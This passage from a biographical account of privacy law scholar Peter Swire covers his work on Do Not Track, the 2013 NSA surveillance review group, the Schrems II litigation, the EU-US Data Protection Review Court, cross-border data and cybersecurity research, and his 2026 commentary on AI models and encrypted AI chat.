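The two sides also disagreed about defaults. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its new browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Microsoft said that people would prefer a browser that protected their privacy automatically. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, replied that it had promised the government to honor the signal only when users chose it themselves. A lot of money depended on this, because most people never change their settings. Roy Fielding, who helped write the Do Not Track proposal, sided with the advertisers on this point. That September he changed Apache, a widely used program for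 running websites, to ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser. The change lasted a month. When Swire arrived, the group had not agreed on which signals websites should honor.

Swire described the group's progress to the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2013. The same month he published an article in *Wired* on how to prevent a Do Not Track "arms race", in which browsers would block trackers and advertisers would find ways around the blocks.

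In July the co-chairs, Swire and Matthias Schunter, had to choose a text for the group to work from. They rejected the advertising industry's draft, which would have let companies continue collecting much of the same data, and kept the group's own. Swire resigned in August, when he joined Obama's surveillance review and was moving to Georgia Tech. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in September.

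Rejecting the industry's draft may have hastened the industry's departure, but the draft would have given users a setting that did little. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard or planned to. Google had offered the setting in its Chrome browser but ignored the signal on its own websites. Apple removed the setting from Safari in 2019 because an unusual setting can help trackers identify a browser, and Firefox dropped it in February 2025. Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist who had been in the W3C group, called Do Not Track a "failed experiment".

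The outcome fits Swire's 1997 warning that self-regulation weakens without the threat of a law. Members of Congress introduced online privacy bills in 2011, but Congress passed none that required companies to obey the Do Not Track signal. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, was introduced in 2020 and works in much the same way, but its designers meant it to have legal force under laws such as California's privacy act.

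### The Review Group

Obama ordered a review of American surveillance on August 12, 2013, two months after the first stories based on Snowden's leaks, and met the review group's five members on August 27, according to *The Review Group* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI gave the group administrative support. Swire was the group's privacy specialist. Richard Clarke had advised Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush on terrorism, and Michael Morell had been deputy director of the CIA. Geoffrey Stone was a civil liberties scholar at the University of Chicago. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, had run the office in OMB to which Swire had reported in 1999.

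Obama asked them how the United States could collect intelligence in a way that protected national security and helped its foreign policy while respecting privacy, keeping public trust and reducing the risk of leaks. Swire gives the fullest account of how they worked in *Biographical Chapter of Peter Swire*, part of his expert evidence in a later Irish court case. The members had security clearances and could see any information they thought relevant. They visited the main intelligence agencies and questioned senior officials, including the NSA's director, Keith Alexander. Swire led the meetings with European officials and regulators. He also tested his ideas on Clarke and Morell, and was more confident in a reform if they thought it workable. The government checked the group's report for classified information but, Swire says, had no other control over it.

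The White House released *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013) on December 18. All five members agreed on its 46 recommendations. The recommendation that drew the most attention was to end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which showed who called whom and when but not what they said. The members proposed that phone companies or another private body keep the records and that the government get a court order to see them.

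The review group had concluded that the program was "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary, targeted orders. The ACLU of Texas stressed that the group could not find one terrorism investigation in which the program had supplied crucial information. Swire later wrote that officials used to tell critics, in effect, that anyone who saw the secret evidence would want the program too. That argument was harder to make after a former deputy head of the CIA had seen the evidence and signed the report.

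### Too close to the government, or too hard on it?

Many people had expected a whitewash. Four of the members had worked for Democratic presidents, and the fifth, Stone, had hired Obama to teach at Chicago. Critics said the panel was in effect an arm of ODNI. In *The USA FREEDOM Act, the President’s Review Group*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Swire (2015) called this skepticism "perhaps understandable" but said the members had been free to work as they wished. The report is better evidence of the panel's independence than his assurance, since a panel protecting the NSA would be unlikely to have recommended ending its best-known program. The skeptical blog emptywheel conceded the point in the headline *Turns Out, Committee to Make You Love the Dragnet Soured on the Dragnet*.

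The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still disappointed. It objected that mass surveillance was just as bad if private companies stored the records. The NSA could then search them only with a court's approval, but the objection is fair to the extent that someone would still be storing records of everyone's calls.

Other critics doubted that the group had learned enough about the NSA. A writer for Lawfare was "stunned" to hear that the group had spent only one day at the agency. The group's staff replied that the group had also met NSA personnel many times over three months at a secure site in Washington, and that the agency had answered all its requests for information. The writer accepted that the NSA had apparently supplied whatever the group wanted, but still wanted to know more about the group's fact-finding.

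Defenders also argued that a program might prevent a future attack even if it had not yet prevented one. Morell himself wrote that December that the phone records program could have helped stop the September 11 attacks, and that the group wanted to change it without giving up the ability to search the records. The recommendation was consistent with this, since it kept the searches but took the database away from the government. The finding of "not essential" describes the program's record up to 2013 and cannot rule out a later success. But if targeted orders could have produced the same records in time, as the group concluded, the bulk database added little protection against future attacks either.

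### From the report to the USA FREEDOM Act

According to Swire, officials told the group in January 2014 that Obama had accepted 70% of its recommendations "in letter or spirit". That wording is loose, and the figure was the administration's own. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under section 215 and left the phone records with the companies.

Congress adopted a weaker version of Recommendation 28. In 2004 Swire had suggested a devil's advocate for the secret court, and the Review Group proposed public interest advocates who would represent privacy and civil liberties there. Congress instead created a panel of outside experts, whom the judges are to appoint when a case "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law". The judges decide which cases qualify, so an expert cannot join one uninvited. The court had named six experts by the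 time Swire gave his Irish evidence. The panel was still a real change for a court that had normally heard only one side.

Swire's CV says that the act's major provisions "were based on" the report. He was more careful in his 2015 article, which described a "close fit" and credited many others, including the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that had published its own critical study of the phone program. A federal appeals court had also ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorize bulk collection, and the section was about to expire, so Congress had to act.

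In his Irish evidence, Swire also matched ten proposals from his 2004 article with later reforms. Some of the matches are loose. For example, he matched his proposal for regular reviews by an inspector general with the creation of the oversight board, which is a different kind of body. Facebook had selected him as an expert in that case, and showing that American surveillance law had improved helped the company.

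The act left out some of what the group wanted, including a general rule against bulk collection. In 2015 Swire was still urging the administration to back strong encryption and to consider more protection for Americans whose messages the NSA picks up while targeting foreigners. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, more than fourteen years later than Swire had wanted.

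## Georgia Tech, legal practice and cross-border data, 2013–2026

Swire moved to Georgia Tech, which has no law school, in August 2013. He joined the Scheller College of Business as the Huang Professor of Law and Ethics and held its Holder chair from 2017 to 2022. He was also associate director for policy at the university's Institute for Information Security and Privacy from 2014 to 2021. In 2021 he became a professor in the new School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, part of the College of Computing. His CV dates his J.Z. Liang Chair there from 2023, and Georgia Tech's *Peter Swire* describes the post as joint with the business school.

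Swire teaches a course on privacy technology, policy and law with the computer scientist Annie Antón, and another on information security strategy. In 2018 he published a framework for teaching the parts of cybersecurity that are not code. Engineers often describe a network as a stack of seven layers, from the cables at the bottom to the applications at the top. Swire added three more, for organizations, governments and international relations. Training a company's staff to spot fake emails belongs in the eighth layer, a law against hacking in the ninth, and a treaty on cybercrime in the tenth.

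### The Irish case

In January 2015 Swire became senior counsel at Alston & Bird, a law firm based in Atlanta. He advises its clients on privacy and cybersecurity under the university's rules on outside consulting. His CV does not list the clients.

Facebook selected Swire as an expert witness in the Irish case known as "Schrems II". Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, had already won the case that ended Safe Harbor. He then challenged Facebook's other legal basis for sending Europeans' data to the United States, standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The Irish data protection regulator took the question to the Irish High Court.

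Swire testified in early 2017 that American safeguards against surveillance, taken together, were at least equivalent to Europe's. His testimony covered the secret surveillance court, the reforms that followed Snowden's leaks, and the ways a person could complain or sue. He later warned in *Le Monde* that Europe might end up blocking transfers to the United States while data still flowed freely to China.

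Judge Caroline Costello of the High Court was not persuaded. She shared the regulator's concerns and referred the case to the EU's top court. To sue in an American federal court, a person must show a real injury, a requirement called "standing", and few people can prove that an intelligence agency has read their messages. Costello called standing "an extraordinarily difficult hurdle", a finding Propp and Swire (2020) quote in *After Schrems II*.

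On July 16, 2020, the EU court struck down Privacy Shield, the replacement for Safe Harbor, which more than 5,300 companies used. The court held that American surveillance programs collected too much and that Europeans had no independent court to complain to. It upheld the standard clauses, but companies had to stop using them where the receiving country's law made them ineffective. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent, Meta, about $1.3 billion for transferring data under those clauses.

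Propp and Swire objected that the court had held the United States to a standard that European intelligence services did not have to meet, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The objection was fair on grounds of consistency, but it did not help Europeans who had nowhere to bring a complaint, and most of the article was about how to create a remedy for them.

### Who paid for the research

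Swire's CV lists more than $1 million since 2015 from the Hewlett Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, companies and others for research on how governments obtain data held abroad. It does not give the amount that came from companies. He was also on a team that won $1.7 million from the Commerce Department for work on online identity, and he shared a $150,000 National Science Foundation planning grant on privacy and security in AI research.

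In 2016, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing privacy rules for internet providers, partly because all of a customer's traffic passes through them. Swire and two colleagues from Alston & Bird argued in a 125-page working paper, which drew criticism for its funding, that providers see less than people think. *What Your ISP (Probably) Knows About You*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, summarized their reasons: people use several devices and connections, websites increasingly encrypt their traffic, and some users route everything through a virtual private network, which hides it from the provider.

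Broadband for America, a coalition that included AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, provided part of the funding, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Providers Lack 'Comprehensive View' Of Consumers' Web Activity, Report Says*. Georgia Tech paid for the rest. The conclusion suited the coalition, since strict rules for providers are harder to defend if websites know more about their users. Jeff Chester, the consumer advocate who had opposed a privacy office in the Commerce Department, objected to the coalition's role, according to Next TV's *Study*.

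Swire replied that the paper expressed his own views. Alston & Bird mentioned the funding when it announced the paper. Other critics accepted most of the technical facts but thought readers could draw the wrong conclusions from them. Encryption hides what is on a page, for example, but in 2016 a provider could usually still see which site a customer was visiting, and the name of a clinic or a debt counselor can reveal a lot by itself.

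Swire presented the findings to the Senate Commerce Committee that July, in *How Will the FCC's Proposed Privacy Regulations Affect Consumers and Competition?* In October the FCC adopted rules requiring providers to get consent before using browsing histories. Congress repealed the rules in 2017.

### Evidence held in another country

A detective in Delhi may need emails that an American company holds. Traditionally, such requests went from one government to another under a treaty, which could take many months. One possible solution was to give countries with good enough legal safeguards a faster route to the evidence. Swire and Justin Hemmings, one of his co-authors on the internet provider paper, compared this to the program that lets citizens of approved countries visit the United States without a visa.

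In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, under which approved governments can send requests for data directly to American companies. Swire says the act included his Georgia Tech project's main recommendations. The idea also had support from the Justice Department, which had been pursuing a similar agreement with Britain since at least 2016. Later in 2018 Swire used money from a Carnegie fellowship to help found the Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes research on these questions. He is its research director.

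### From a proposal to a review court

Under Privacy Shield, a European who suspected American surveillance could complain to an ombudsperson in the State Department. The EU court rejected this because the ombudsperson belonged to the executive branch and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. In August 2020, Swire and Propp, a former government lawyer, proposed a two-stage process.

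First, privacy officers inside the intelligence agencies would investigate. They already handled complaints and could read top secret files. They would tell the complainant only that there had been no violation or that any violation had been corrected, since a fuller answer could help spies find out whether they were being watched. The surveillance court would then review the investigation and could order an agency to correct or delete data. Because complainants would know too little to decide whether to appeal, Propp and Swire suggested making the appeal automatic. The court's panel of outside experts could argue the complainant's side.

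The standing requirement was the main legal obstacle. Propp and Swire based their solution on the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask an agency for documents and then go to court if the agency handles the request badly. The requester does not have to prove any other injury. A new statute could likewise require agencies to investigate surveillance complaints and let judges review whether they had done so properly. A writer on Lawfare, which had published the proposal, called it a "practical idea".

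In 2021, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that people need a concrete injury even when Congress has given them a right to sue. This made the federal court route look much less secure. Congress could have created a special tribunal instead, but opponents would almost certainly have challenged any law protecting its judges from dismissal. In early 2022 Propp and Swire, now writing with the French law professor Théodore Christakis, explained how the executive branch could create an independent body without a statute.

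President Biden took that route in October 2022, when his executive order and a Justice Department regulation set up the Data Protection Review Court. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates a complaint, and three judges can then review the result. The judges come from outside the government and serve fixed terms. The attorney general appoints them but does not supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. Their decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

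The new court resembles the 2020 proposal in many ways, including an advocate for the complainant's interests and the same guarded final answer to the complainant. But it is not a federal court, and it has no statutory basis. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026), in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, recalled that they had suggested this non-statutory legal basis when many advocacy groups thought a statute was necessary. The dates support their account, though the resemblance alone cannot show that the negotiators took the design from their articles.

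The three argued that October that the court could meet Europe's requirements for independence and effectiveness, according to the Atlantic Council. In July 2023 the European Commission agreed and approved the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, the successor to Privacy Shield. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the decision. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, giving more weight to the protections the U.S. judges actually had than to the kind of legal text that had created them (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and Latombe appealed.

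### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Under the Data Privacy Framework, the FTC polices the companies that join, and the review court handles complaints about surveillance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Schrems's organization, noyb, responded with the headline *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). Others claimed that the reasoning applied equally to the review court.

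Christakis and his co-authors disputed that claim in July. Their best argument was that the Supreme Court had stopped Congress from limiting the president's power to dismiss officials, whereas the executive branch had itself limited its power over the review court's judges. In *United States v. Nixon*, during Watergate, the Supreme Court held that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. The three also argued that the new ruling left open the question of officials who act as judges, and that the Constitution lets lower-ranking officials keep some protection from dismissal. The point about officials who act as judges is weaker, because the Court could still decide that question against them.

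Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) was more pessimistic about the framework but agreed that the ruling did not extend to limits the executive had imposed on itself. It treated the FTC's loss of independence as a serious problem, because EU law calls for an independent authority to supervise companies. Swire and his co-authors took no position on this. They pointed out that companies could instead use the standard contract clauses, which already covered most transatlantic transfers. In 2020 Propp and Swire had thought the clauses unlikely to survive further lawsuits.

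It is harder to say how long the executive will keep its promise. The three argued that the government would have to go through a public process and give reasons to repeal the regulation. But a president can revoke an executive order at any time. In early 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps oversee the surveillance safeguards, leaving it with too few members to act. In 2020, Propp and Swire had cited similar vacancies as one reason not to rely on the board.

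Swire filed a brief supporting the board's independence. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted in *Swire Submits Amicus Brief* (2025) that the American government had itself told European courts and negotiators that the board was independent. A district judge ruled for the dismissed members, and the government appealed. By August 2026 the appeals court had paused the case to wait for the decision in *Slaughter*.

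The framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organizations (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). EU and US officials said that *Slaughter* did not threaten it, and the European Commission's representative distinguished company oversight from government access, as Swire had. Europe's data protection authorities had asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Latombe's appeal was pending, and Schrems was preparing another challenge.

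### Data localization and cybersecurity

Swire's 1998 book with Litan cataloged how European limits on data transfers might affect ordinary business. Since about 2022, he has applied a similar method to computer security. He argues that keeping data within a country's borders, which governments often assume is safer, can help attackers, who ignore the law and move data wherever they like.

A 2024 paper by Swire and colleagues, including CrowdStrike's senior vice president for data science, examined three kinds of defensive work. Defenders compare usernames, internet addresses and other personal data from many places to spot attacks. They follow intruders who break into a company's European network and then move to its American one. They also hire testers to attack their own systems, which is harder if the testers aren't allowed to see account details stored in another country. In the paper's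 model, halving the number of sensors more than doubled the average time needed to detect an attack. The Cross-Border Data Forum described these findings in *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* (2026).

In 2025 Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo reviewed a widely used international security standard and found that limits on cross-border data transfers would harm 13 of its 14 main groups of controls.

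The argument is plausible, but neither figure measures the effect of an actual law. The model shows what happens if defenders lose half their sensors, and they might lose far fewer under a real transfer limit. The count of 13 does not measure how much each control would be weakened. CrowdStrike also sells security services that depend on data from customers around the world, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

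### Personal data as a "dual-use" technology

Swire accepts some limits on where data can flow. In 2024 the Biden administration and Congress each restricted sales of Americans' personal data to China and other adversaries. Swire and Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, examined these restrictions in a 2026 article for the *Virginia Journal of International Law*. They treat personal data as a "dual-use" technology, a term that export law applies to goods with both civilian and military uses. For example, a shop can use a phone's location history to choose advertisements, and a foreign spy can use it to follow a soldier home.

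The article describes a possible alliance between privacy advocates and national security officials, who had usually been on opposite sides. The two groups may want the same limit for different reasons. A ban on selling location data to China does not stop an American company from misusing it, so the alliance could leave privacy advocates with only part of what they want.

A ban on data exports is also in some tension with the research on localization, because it keeps data at home. Swire responds by distinguishing between countries. He wants defenders to share data with allies, "although presumably not with adversary countries". Governments then have to decide which countries are allies and which are adversaries, and European judges have twice found American data protection inadequate.

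### Writing on artificial intelligence

Swire's work on AI mostly extends these interests. In 2024 he and three others co-wrote a law review article on how to reconcile the EU's rules on data protection, AI and cybersecurity.

In May 2026 Swire wrote about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and similar systems that find flaws in software. In *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, Swire (2026) quoted figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed attack using it. That time fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025 and then to about 20 hours. Swire asked governments not to add limits on sharing security data and to consider an explicit exception for it. He also wanted Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyberattacks that was due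 to expire that September. Faster attacks make delays more harmful, but he did not identify a case in which a transfer law had delayed a defender.

The same month, Meta announced private conversations with its AI assistant in WhatsApp. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) explained how the system works. An outside company relays each message so that Meta does not learn who sent it. The user's phone checks that Meta's server is running the published software, then encrypts the message so that only a sealed area of the server's hardware can read it. The AI model answers from inside that area, and the conversation is erased afterwards.

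Christakis and Swire called this the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation can read it. It is not quite the same, because users have to trust the chip maker, the relay company and the software. Outside auditors found eight serious flaws, which Meta fixed before launch. Christakis and Swire had not tested the system themselves, and they noted that researchers had broken into similar hardware. The design also reopens the "going dark" debate, because Meta cannot give the police conversations it cannot read.

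In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. Swire gave *Scientific American* his view of the administration's motives, saying its "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included", according to Georgia Tech's *Peter Swire in the Scientific American*. The models were available again on July 1.

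### Textbooks and honors

Many privacy professionals know Swire from the textbooks he writes for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies people in the field. In 2007 he and Sol Bermann wrote the official reference for its main exam. In 2012 he and Kenesa Ahmad published two books, one on American law for private companies and the other on privacy law and practice worldwide. He and Kennedy-Mayo wrote new editions of the book on American law in 2018, 2020 and 2024.

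Swire lists nine titles in *Books*. Six are IAPP volumes, three of them later editions. Two are committee reports, one from the Review Group and one from a National Academies study of the future of encryption. The ninth is his 1998 book with Litan.

The IAPP, which publishes Swire's textbooks, gave him its Privacy Leadership Award in 2015 for his work in government, universities and industry. The Future of Privacy Forum, where he is a fellow, has selected several of his papers for its annual collection for policymakers, including the "golden age" article, his 2015 Senate testimony on encryption and the 2020 redress proposal. The forum also gave him an award for academic scholarship in 2019. Swire won the Carnegie fellowship in a national competition in 2018. He was one of 31 people chosen, and the $200,000 award supported a project on protecting human rights and national security as countries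 tighten control over data.
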